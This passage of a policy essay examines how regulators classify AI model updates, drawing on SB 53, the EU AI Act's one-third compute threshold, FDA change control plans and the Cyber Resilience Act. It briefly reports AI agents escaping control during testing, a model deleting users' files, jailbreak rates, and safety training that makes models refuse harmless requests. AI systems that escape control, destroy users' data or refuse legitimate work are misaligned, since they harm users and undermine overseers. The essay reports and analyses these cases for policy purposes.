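A version number is a poor guide to how much a model's risks have changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was numbered only one step above GPT-5.2-Codex, but it was the first model the company classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) is dated 5 February, the week of the launch, so nobody accused the company of using a small version number to avoid a report.

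The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against deception and sabotage that its own framework required. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. OpenAI's defence depended on its judgement that the model couldn't work on its own for long periods. Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) that OpenAI based this judgement on indirect tests and internal experts' opinions, because it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

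Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Its paper *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* discusses the case under the heading "Evading the rules". If the critics are right, OpenAI generously interpreted a vague rule that it had written itself.

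*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project alleged three more breaches in September 2026. Under the governance framework that OpenAI published in May, the company assigns each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not include these tiers. OpenAI said that it was confident in its compliance. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

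The earlier complaint is about missing safeguards, and the later one is about missing risk ratings. Neither is about a modification threshold, since OpenAI published a system card for each release, including the one it called a preview.

Neither complaint has led to an official finding. In February, California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation. The state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack concerns how OpenAI tested experimental models and what it told the public about its safeguards. SB 53 may change, because OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

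There is no proven case of an AI developer passing off a change above a legal modification threshold as one below it. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and outsiders would see little sign of a successful relabeling. In the documented disputes, developers relied on favourable readings and release stages, and they would probably use the same methods for a modified model.

### The EU's one-third line

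A numerical threshold makes it harder to describe a large change as minor. The European Commission has set one for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company whose modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model should expect the Commission to treat the company as the provider of a new model.

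The consequences depend on the original model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier must meet the documentation duties for its own modification. If the original carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet heavier duties, such as evaluating the model and reducing its risks. Crossing the threshold therefore increases the burden most for modifiers of the most capable models.

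A jump like this rewards anyone who stops just short of it, as with the notches in Pakistan's income tax. Suppose a developer trained the original model with 3 × 10^25 operations, so that the line is at 1 × 10^25. A company wants to spend 1.2 × 10^25 on modifying it:

| Plan | Compute used | Share of the original | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes |
| One run, trimmed | 0.96 × 10^25 | 32% | No |
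| Two runs, counted separately | 0.6 × 10^25 each | 20% each | No |
| Two runs, counted together | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes |

The company could give up a fifth of its planned training, or keep all of it by splitting the run in two. The law firm Orrick points out that the Commission's guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications add up. It advises companies to keep a running total, because other parts of the guidelines treat a model's training as cumulative. A less cautious company could interpret the omission as permission to count each modification separately.

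The threshold is also only an "indicative criterion". The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still treat a company at 32% as a provider. This discourages companies from deliberately staying just below the threshold, but it brings back some of the vagueness that a number was supposed to remove.

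Compute is a weak measure of risk, because a small amount of training can change how a model behaves, while a large run might only teach it another language. OpenAI hasn't published the compute behind its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but an update that combined fresher data with a new reward signal probably needed far less than a third of the original training compute. The one-third threshold wouldn't have applied to that update anyway, since OpenAI was modifying its own model.

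If a modification stays below the threshold, Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for it, even though the AI Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the provider what it did. A substantial change could therefore go undocumented because the modifier has no duty to document it and the provider doesn't know about it. Orrick suggests that providers use their contracts to require modifiers to report changes.

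One advantage of a numerical threshold for enforcement is that researchers with compute figures from many modifiers could look for an unusual cluster just under one third. But companies below the threshold don't have to report their compute, so most of the data needed to find such a cluster doesn't exist. No one has yet documented a company trimming or splitting a training run to stay under the threshold.

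The Boeing 737 shows how gradual change can cause trouble even when nobody is trying to avoid a rule. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that regulators first certified in 1967. The original was designed to sit close to the ground, when passengers usually boarded by stairs, so the MAX's engines had to go in an awkward position. Reviewers who look only at the latest change can miss a problem that comes from combining it with much older decisions.

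### Change logs and recorded reasons

A published change log is the easiest way to check a developer's label for an update. Outsiders can use its dated entries to spot several small changes made in quick succession and to compare the developer's descriptions with how the model behaves. This would catch large updates carelessly split into small ones, and some contradictions between what a company tells customers and regulators.

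Checking labels against release notes would miss any update that the developer leaves out, and many entries are too vague to help. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 by describing better coding, deeper web research and a plan that users can adjust while the model works. That description is useful to customers, but it doesn't show how much the model's risks have changed. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* recommends standardized public documentation for every model change, which would at least make entries comparable. Developers would need permission to delay some details, because a full description of a security fix can help attackers find systems that don't have it yet.

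A regulator could also require developers to record why they classified each change as minor. Makers of medical devices already do something similar when they decide that a software change needs no new FDA clearance. A useful record would contain:

- what the developer changed, and the last assessed version it compared the new one with;
- which tests it ran and how the results differed;
- who made the decision, and whether anyone objected.

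Such records would be most useful against generous readings, because a developer must commit to its reasons before anyone knows how the update will turn out. They can also reveal a motive. Congressional investigators could reconstruct the MCAS decision seven years later because Boeing employees had written in a compliance database that using a new name would cost money.

But nobody outside Boeing acted on that entry before the crashes, so a record has little effect unless someone independent reads it. Employees who expect a regulator to read their reasons will also phrase them more carefully. Publishing the reasons allows quicker scrutiny. OpenAI explained its reading of the autonomy condition in its GPT-5.3-Codex safety report, and critics challenged it within days.

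### Audits and outside tests

The most direct way to find a false description is for an auditor to compare the public label with internal test results, training records and messages between engineers. The auditor doesn't need to check every update. If a developer classifies 200 changes a year as minor and the auditor examines 20 at random, each mislabeled change has a 10% chance of being found, assuming the auditor recognizes it. If five of the 200 are mislabeled, the chance of finding at least one is about 41%.

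Even this modest programme could change a developer's choice. In the earlier Californian example, relabeling stops being cheaper than reporting at 10%.

Audits fail if the regulator delegates too much of the work to the company or never considers the findings together. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept approval of the main safety analyses covering MCAS, but later delegated that too. The international panel found that information about MCAS had reached "disconnected groups" within the process, which made its implications hard to see. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if one team reviewed a model's new tools and another reviewed its extra training.

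A company can also resist requests for information. In the November lawsuit, the Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Asking is still worthwhile, because the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court hasn't ruled on these allegations.

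Outside testers who can reach a model through its public interface don't need the company's cooperation. They can run the same prompts before and after an update, or every day, and notice changes the developer never announced. This makes outside tests the best way to check whether a model has changed while its version name stayed the same. SplxAI's work on GPT-4.1 also shows that testers can measure a difference in safety when the developer has published no report.

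The main weakness of outside testing is that testers can't compare the new version with the old one unless they tested the old one before the developer withdrew it. They may also miss rare behaviour, dangerous abilities that the model's filters conceal, and versions that the developer uses only internally. A measured change in behaviour doesn't prove that the developer described a major update as minor, because someone still has to decide how large a change must be to count as major.

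### Whistleblowers and penalties

An employee may know that a label is wrong even when no document proves it. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report certain dangers or violations, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who helped build a mislabeled update might not be protected.

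Whistleblowing works best when someone recognizes the problem and believes it breaks a rule. Many whistleblowers helped the House committee, but its investigation began only after the second crash. In 2015 and 2016, Boeing employees asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to a faulty sensor. They didn't take the question to the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to. Protection from retaliation would have helped little if they accepted their colleagues' reassurances.

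Penalties for false statements make lying riskier but have much less effect on descriptions that are technically true. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, and the company agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty under a deal that deferred prosecution. The case centred on what Boeing's pilots told the FAA about how widely MCAS could operate, not on the 2013 decision to call it an addition to Speed Trim. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot in 2022.

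SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements would probably work in a similar way. It could apply to a developer that denied any increase in a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks when its own tests had found one. It would be much harder to use against a developer that published accurate test results and called the change minor. A large developer can also rewrite the part of its framework that explains when a model counts as substantially modified, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An update that needed a report under the old wording might then not need one, and the developer wouldn't have to make a false statement.

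## Approving classes of change in advance

Arguments about whether a change is minor usually start when the developer is ready to release it. A regulator can settle the question earlier by approving a class of changes in advance, within stated limits and with a stated test procedure. If a safety patch falls within that class, the developer can release it without a new assessment. The most developed version of this approach is the FDA's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for medical devices.

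### How the FDA's plans work

In 2022 Congress changed the law so that a manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for a change that follows a plan the FDA has already authorized. The agency's current guidance for AI devices, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), was issued that August and recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely impact. The FDA's 2024 version explains these parts in detail. A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, so most security patches don't need a plan.

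In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive-care software monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer expects to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

The manufacturer begins with a **description of modifications**, which lists each planned change and the performance it must reach. The retrained monitor must raise significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA uses letters as placeholders for the figures. If, for example, the original detected 90% of unstable patients and the margin were 2 points, the tests would have to rule out a sensitivity below 88% at the chosen confidence level.

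Comparing each version with the original device prevents small losses from adding up. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before it, five updates that each lost 2 points could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule.

The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The test data must stay separate from the training data, and the tests compare the new version with the original device and the previous version. If a change causes a failure the manufacturer can't resolve, it commits to recording the failure and not releasing the change. The FDA also asks how users will learn about the update, how the manufacturer will monitor it, and whether there are criteria for rolling it back.

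In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how one change could affect another, and considers their combined effect. The FDA reviews the whole plan as part of the application to sell the device. If they can't resolve a problem with the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and the FDA may still authorize the device.

Once it has an authorized plan, the manufacturer checks before each update whether the plan lists the change and whether the company followed the protocol and met its targets. If so, it can release the update, record its analysis and tell users what has changed.

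A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer retrains the monitor and discovers that it can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the plan included no tests for predictions. In another example, the plan lists the retraining of ventilator software, but the manufacturer has to use a different standard for the correct answers in its tests. That departs from the protocol, so it also requires a new submission. Departing from a plan can make a device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

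Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission as well. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, adds that a plan applies to the version of the device the agency authorized it with. If the manufacturer significantly changes that device in some other way, it has to establish the plan again.

The August 2025 guidance also contains a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan under the guidance isn't blanket permission for new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

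At least one company has used a plan for a substantial update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a new version of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The updated model had to meet the original device's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The protocol also required checking that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

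### Why few device makers have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices identified, only 43 (5.4%) had an authorized plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

The researchers also examined how much manufacturers' plans revealed:

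| Element reported | Share of the 43 plans |
|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

For more than a quarter of the plans, outsiders therefore couldn't find all the information they would need to judge an update. This is a weakness in public reporting, and the FDA may have seen more.

Dabek and colleagues called the low use a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices and attributed it to "unidentified barriers". They found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, so inexperience is probably not the main obstacle.

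Timing may explain part of the result. The FDA authorized the first plan in the third quarter of 2023 and didn't finish its guidance until December 2024, when about a year of the study period was left. Plans are also optional, and many manufacturers may not expect to change their models. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, describes marketed AI devices as generally "locked" after authorization.

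That could be a result of reassessment duties. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, write that the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead manufacturers in Europe to sell devices with models that don't change. This is an expert judgement, and one author works for the device maker Philips, but it supports the concern that reassessment duties deter patches. They also argue that a plan is only as flexible as the regulator allows, which could discourage manufacturers from preparing one.

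Cost may be another reason. Suppose a plan costs $3 million to prepare and each patch released under it costs $0.2 million in testing and waiting. The patch in the earlier payoff model was worth $0.8 million to its developer, so the developer would gain $0.6 million by releasing it under the plan. It would take five such patches to recover the cost of the plan. A manufacturer that expects to update its device once or twice has little reason to write a plan.

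Frontier AI developers update their products much more often, so they should gain more from advance approval. But The Future Society counted very few announced safety updates, so a plan limited to safety patches would be worthwhile only if developers released many more without announcing them.

The FDA still supports change control plans despite their low uptake. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that the agency refused an exemption from premarket review for software that helps doctors detect disease in medical images, and reaffirmed the plans as its preferred way to handle later updates.

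### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it in the initial conformity assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. A recruitment tool that learns from recruiters' feedback could keep adjusting its rankings without a new assessment, as long as it stayed within the limits the provider had assessed.

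The definition of substantial modification may extend the same benefit to systems that don't learn on their own, because it excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. Under this reading, a vendor could plan in that assessment for engineers to retrain its recruitment tool every year on recent applications. The reading would also help with safety patches, which engineers usually design and release themselves.

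The Act is much less specific than the FDA's guidance. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act doesn't say how precisely a provider must define its planned changes. An inspector could check a plan for "retraining on applications from the last twelve months, with no more than a 1-point difference in error rates between men and women", but "regular improvements to accuracy" would cover almost any change.

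CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A vendor that assesses its tool only for entry-level retail jobs saves money at the start. But if a customer then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, the customer may have made a substantial modification, in which case it legally becomes the provider and must have the system assessed again. A vendor that assesses both uses at the start pays for more tests but spares its customers this work.

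A broad first assessment is useful if the vendor has tested everything it covers. Otherwise, the vendor can use it to relabel future changes in advance. The FDA reduces this risk by reviewing each plan, but most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU will be able to assess their own systems. They could in effect approve their own change classes, and a regulator might not examine the wording until something went wrong. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so it is too early to know how providers will use this freedom.

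In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to EU medical device law, which would bring it closer to the FDA's system. Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but warn that it covers only changes a manufacturer can predict at the time of application, and that developers of innovative AI often can't predict their changes that early.

### A cap on total emissions

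One approach in US air law doesn't require companies to predict their changes. Under rules the Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2002, a factory or power plant can obtain a plantwide applicability limit, which caps its total annual emissions of a pollutant. The owner can then replace boilers or add production lines without going through New Source Review for that pollutant, as long as the whole plant stays below the cap. Other permit rules may still apply.

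Regulators normally set the cap by taking the plant's average emissions over a two-year baseline period and adding the amount that would count as a significant increase. A plant that averaged 1,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year would get a cap of 1,040 tons. The cap lasts ten years, and the owner must monitor emissions and keep a running total for the previous twelve months.

Under this system, an owner gains nothing by splitting a project into smaller parts, because the emissions from all the parts count toward the same total. The owner also doesn't need to argue that a project is "routine". An owner who wants to expand a plant also has a reason to cut emissions elsewhere on the site.

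The same design is difficult to apply to AI because a model's risk has no unit like tons of sulfur dioxide. A regulator could cap a model's scores on a fixed set of tests, such as the share of hacking tasks it completes. Each risk would need its own cap, or a developer could offset a gain in hacking ability by making the model flatter users less. Instruments in a chimney measure emissions directly, but tests sample only a small part of what a general-purpose model can do, and a developer could train its model to pass them.

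### A plan for a frontier model

A practical plan for a frontier model could combine the two designs by listing permitted changes and capping how far they can together move the model from the version last fully assessed. The plan below has three classes of change. Its figures are illustrative, and a regulator would need test data to set real ones.

| | Blocking update | Instruction change | Refusal retraining |
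|---|---|---|---|
| **What it permits** | Adding or tightening software that blocks requests, answers or actions | Rewriting the system prompt to restrict or correct behaviour | Training the model to refuse a harmful kind of request |
| **Limits** | Removes or loosens no existing block | Adds no tools, permissions or data sources | Uses at most 0.1% of the original training compute; at most five rounds between full assessments |
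| **Tests before release** | Stops 95% of attack prompts that the engineers haven't seen; wrongly blocks at most 0.5 points more ordinary requests than the assessed version | The same limit on wrongly blocked requests, plus standard tests for flattery and unapproved actions | All the tests for the other two classes, plus dangerous-capability tests with filters off; no score more than 2 points above the assessed version |
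| **Rollback rule** | Restore the old settings within an hour if wrongful blocking exceeds the limit | Restore the old prompt within an hour if a behaviour test fails after release | Restore the old weights within a day if any limit is exceeded, and keep the new filter on |
| **Notice** | Tell the regulator within two business days after release | Tell the regulator within two business days after release | Tell the regulator and business customers five business days before release |

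"The assessed version" always means the last version to receive a full assessment, as in the FDA's comparison with the original device. Five rounds of retraining therefore share one 2-point allowance. The plan would expire at the next full assessment, when the developer could propose new limits.

The tests have to be large enough to detect a breach. If the assessed version wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary requests, the limit is 1.5%. In a test of 500 requests, chance alone could move the measured rate by almost 0.9 points in either direction, which is too much to tell 1% from 1.5%. With 10,000 requests, chance would move it by only about 0.2 points, and a developer could run a test of that size automatically.

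Under this plan, the developer in the earlier example, which discovers a flaw on Monday, could test and release a new filter on Tuesday and tell the regulator by Thursday. When the retrained model is ready on Wednesday, the developer could start the notice period and the tests together, then release the model the following Wednesday. The filter would offer some protection in the meantime. A typical evaluation under the EU code takes at least 28 days.

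Suppose instead that the retrained model scores 4 points higher than the assessed version on hacking tasks. It no longer fits the class, so the developer must complete the ordinary assessment before releasing the model. The filter can stay in place because it passed its own tests.

The EU code has no procedure for approving changes like these in advance. A developer could describe the plan in its Model Report, but the plan would have the effect of an FDA authorization only if the AI Office issued guidance or revised the code. In California, a large developer could already publish similar classes of change in the part of its safety framework that explains when a model counts as substantially modified. The developer would set the limits itself, without a regulator's approval.

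### Flaws that nobody expected

The plan lists kinds of repair instead of particular flaws, so it can cover flaws nobody foresaw. Critics of such plans can reasonably argue that the worst flaws are often of this kind. OpenAI hadn't expected GPT-4o to become so sycophantic, but its first repair, a new system prompt, would have fitted the instruction class. After GPT-5.6 deleted users' files, OpenAI changed the standing instructions and later made its coding software check what a command was about to delete. Both measures could fit the plan. The deletion check could fall under the blocking class, which covers actions as well as requests and answers.

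However, if OpenAI had wanted to fix GPT-4o's sycophancy by retraining the model, it couldn't have used the refusal class. A broader class for "behavioural retraining" would have covered that fix, but it might also have covered the update that made the model sycophantic. A new kind of fix would also have to go through the ordinary process, so a plan can speed up familiar fixes but can't guarantee a quick response to every flaw.

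### Large changes inside a permitted class

A class of changes that looks harmless can also include a major one. In the FDA's patient-monitor example, the manufacturer followed its planned retraining procedure and produced a model that could predict instability, which the original couldn't. The problem was discovered because the manufacturer tested for the ability and wanted to advertise it. A frontier developer might never advertise, or even notice, a new ability to plan a cyberattack.

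The capability tests and the limit on retraining rounds reduce this risk. Random checks of training data would help too, because a developer could mix coding examples into a dataset labelled "refusals". CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, though it acknowledges that this would add to developers' work.

A plan alone does little to remove the incentive to relabel large upgrades. In the earlier payoff model, reporting the major upgrade cost $21 million. Passing it off as refusal retraining would cost perhaps $0.2 million in tests and waiting, plus the expected penalty, so the developer would still prefer to mislabel it whenever the expected penalty was below $20.8 million. The plan could make detection more likely, because the developer would have to notify the regulator and produce test results that an auditor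 could repeat, leaving more evidence than if it called the upgrade minor outside the plan.

Stricter limits make a plan safer but less useful. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, which may be one reason so few device makers use one. If AI regulators are equally cautious, the fast route might cover hardly any of developers' patches.

### Models with no fixed purpose

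A change made under an FDA plan must keep the device within its intended use, such as warning nurses about unstable patients. General-purpose models like GPT or Claude have no comparable limit. CERRE observes that they usually lack an initial conformity assessment that defines their purpose, so regulators can't apply the substantial-modification test to them in the same way.

For frontier models covered by the EU code, the Model Report could provide a different baseline. A developer can compare a patched model's test results with those in the report to show that the patch hasn't increased the model's risks, and doesn't first have to define everything the model is for. This works best for the dangers that the developer has tested. It offers less assurance about ordinary uses. For example, a patch that makes the model refuse more cybersecurity questions could break a tool that companies use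 to find their own vulnerabilities.

An update made under an approved plan can still cause problems of this kind in products that depend on the model. In CERRE's hospital example, a change control plan covered the update that could disrupt the postoperative alarm system.

The five days' notice before refusal retraining would give business customers time for some testing of the new model. Some customers will need longer, and a developer could let them keep the old version for a few weeks. That version would still have the flaw in its weights, so the developer should require them to keep the new filter on until they move to the repaired model.

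## Exempting safety patches

A change control plan helps only if the developer wrote it and the regulator accepted it before the flaw appeared. An exemption for safety patches needs no advance plan, and it frees any kind of risk-reducing repair from some or all of a reassessment duty.

The EU already has a rule like this for ordinary software. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), adopted in 2024, sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, but most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027. So the Act shows how such a rule can be written, but there is no record yet of how companies behave under it.

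### The Cyber Resilience Act's rule for security updates

Like the AI Act, the CRA requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the CRA's essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect, which is also the case under the Blue Guide.

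Under Recital 39 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a security update designed to lower cybersecurity risk is not a substantial modification if the product's intended purpose stays the same. The manufacturer may change how the product functions or performs, provided that the sole aim is to reduce that risk. The AI Act contains no equivalent sentence.

New features get no such exemption. Under the recital, a feature is a substantial modification if it changes the product's original functions, type or performance and increases the risk. New features typically increase the risk because they give attackers more to target. The same test applies whether the manufacturer releases the feature alone or with a security fix. Suppose the maker of a photo app repairs its login system and adds a file-import tool in the same update. The repair needs no new assessment, but the import tool might. If it does, the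 repair has to wait for the tool's assessment unless the company releases the two separately.

The CRA also tells manufacturers to keep the two apart. They must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and, where technically feasible, provide security updates separately from functionality updates. Users then get the fix sooner and don't have to accept new features in order to stay safe. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), which Commission staff prepared and which don't represent its official position, give three examples:

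- A smart-home device checks security certificates incorrectly. The manufacturer can fix this by changing one routine, so it should release that fix alone.
- A PDF reader has an outdated component that attackers can exploit. The safer replacement rejects some files that used to open. The manufacturer may release both changes together because it can't separate them.
- A product offers the same feature through several interfaces, and one of them is vulnerable. The manufacturer may switch that interface off, in which case removing the function is itself the security update.

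Exempt updates don't need a new conformity assessment, but manufacturers must still keep their risk assessments and technical documentation up to date, whether or not an update is substantial. Manufacturers that delay a security update can be liable under EU product liability law if its absence leads to damage.

### The Commission's guidance of July 2026

On 27 July 2026 the Commission approved guidance on applying the CRA. The guidance isn't binding, and according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, it won't be formally adopted until every language version is ready. National authorities will probably follow it anyway.

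SKW Schwarz's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a manufacturer has to look beyond the label "major" or "minor" and consider whether an update adds interfaces or outside dependencies, makes new kinds of attack possible, or significantly changes the likelihood or impact of attacks the manufacturer has already considered.

The guidance is stricter on security updates than Recital 39, which depends largely on what the manufacturer designed the update to do. Under the guidance, the update's actual effects also matter. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that a security update may be substantial if it changes the intended purpose beyond what the manufacturer foresaw, or if it introduces "new or increased cybersecurity risks" that the original assessment didn't foresee. The final text mentions updates that materially alter data flows or add interfaces that outsiders can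 reach. A patch that fixes one vulnerability but worsens another can therefore need a new assessment, whatever the manufacturer intended.

The European Commission published a draft of the guidance in March 2026, with examples of changes that would and would not require reassessment. The last column of the table adds analogous AI changes that are not part of the guidance.

| Security update in the draft | Substantial? | Comparable AI change |
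|---|---|---|
| Correcting an input check that attackers could exploit | No | Correcting a filter that misses requests in some languages |
| Tightening firewall rules, or requiring a second login step that the product already offered | No | Blocking more requests, or withdrawing a tool |
| Replacing an outdated encryption method with a stronger one that the manufacturer had already assessed | No | Switching on a safeguard already tested for the Model Report |
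| Ending encryption on the user's device and sending files to a remote service instead | Yes | Replacing a model on a customer's own computers with one on the developer's servers |
| Relying on another company to manage encryption keys | Yes | Sending users' messages to an outside moderation company |

In both substantial cases, the manufacturer is responding to a real security weakness. But the remote service changes the product's purpose, and the outside key manager creates connections that the original risk assessment didn't cover.

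The size of a feature is an equally poor guide to whether adding it is a substantial modification. Under the draft, adding a "remember me" login option is one because it stores login tokens that a thief could steal, but adding group chat to a messaging app is not if the manufacturer planned for it and assessed the risks at the start.

The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* recalls its concern that one security update to a product sold before the Act applies could force the manufacturer to bring the entire product into compliance. That would have been a strong reason to leave old products unpatched, though the Coalition was predicting this effect and hadn't observed it. Before the rule took effect, the Commission's final guidance removed that incentive by limiting the duty to the substantially modified part of the product.

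### Whether the distinction carries over to AI

The exemption legally applies to few AI models. Addleshaw Goddard explains that software that users only access remotely is outside the CRA unless it supports the functions of a covered product. A chatbot on a website is therefore normally not covered, but a downloaded app for the same chatbot is, and the model on the developer's servers may count as part of that app.

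Some high-risk AI systems will fall under both the CRA and the AI Act. The CRA's exemption applies to its own cybersecurity requirements, so a patch could be exempt under the CRA and still be a substantial modification under the AI Act.

In principle, the exemption suits changes to filters and permissions better than changes to weights. An engineer who corrects a certificate check leaves the rest of the program alone, and a reviewer can read the changed lines. Retraining adjusts weights that the model also uses for unrelated tasks. Nobody can tell from reading the changed weights what else the model will do differently, so the developer has to find out by testing.

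The CRA also deals with only one kind of risk, while an AI patch can reduce one danger and increase another.

### Side effects of safety training

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports one of the sharpest trade-offs. Researchers gave two small language models extra safety training based purely on adversarial prompts, then measured how often jailbreaks succeeded and how often the models refused harmless requests. The ranges cover different versions of the training and, in the second row, two sets of test prompts.

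| Measure | Model with 8 billion weights | Model with 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 11.5% → 2.1–3.1% | 20.1% → 0.9–1.1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks | 20–22% → 74–84% | 14–22% → 90–94% |
| Refusals of plain harmless requests | 4.5% → 32–36% | 5.1% → 44–55% |

In the larger model, the training stopped about 84 to 94 more of every 1,000 jailbreak attempts, but it also made the model refuse about 275 to 315 more of every 1,000 plain harmless requests. That would be a bad trade on a service where most requests are harmless. The illustrative change control plan allowed wrongful blocking to rise by 0.5 percentage points, and this training would have raised it by more than fifty times that much.

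As a control, the researchers also tested whether any additional training would have the same effect. Refusals of plain requests rose by only 0.2 points in the larger model and fell by a point in the smaller one, so the adversarial data caused the jump.

Refusals spread to harmless prompts because a model generalizes from its training examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that teaching a model to refuse toxic prompts also makes it more likely to refuse prompts that it processes in a similar way. After safety training, two of the models blocked more than 90% of attacks but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. A smaller model's probability of refusing an entirely normal prompt reached about 10% during training.

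Single words can make a model wrongly refuse a request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the examples of "inject", "drop" and "execute", which can look dangerous but are harmless in routine database work. The researchers extracted such triggers from the harmful training data and built harmless training requests around them. Training on these requests led to far fewer wrongful refusals than training on a standard set of harmless examples, and it still made the models safer. Developers who look for this damage can therefore avoid some of it.

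Safety training can also make a model worse at reasoning, an effect researchers call the "safety tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as J(θ₀) − J(θ), the model's reasoning performance before safety training minus its performance afterwards, or zero if performance hasn't fallen.

How much safety training reduces a model's reasoning ability depends heavily on the training data. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained reasoning models on two safety datasets, SafeChain and DirectRefusal, and tested them on three reasoning benchmarks. Average accuracy fell by 7.09% with SafeChain and by 30.91% with DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal also made the models safer than SafeChain did, so a developer in a hurry might well choose it despite the larger loss in accuracy.

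*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several groups' attempts to reduce the loss of ability from safety training, including choosing better safety examples and freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. A large loss is therefore a risk of safety training, but not an inevitable result.

These experiments suggest a reason to apply the CRA's rule on separate updates to AI models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary training on mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of two models, though less than training on harmful material did. A developer that adds mathematics training to a safety patch could therefore undo part of the patch. Testers would also struggle to tell which change had caused a problem.

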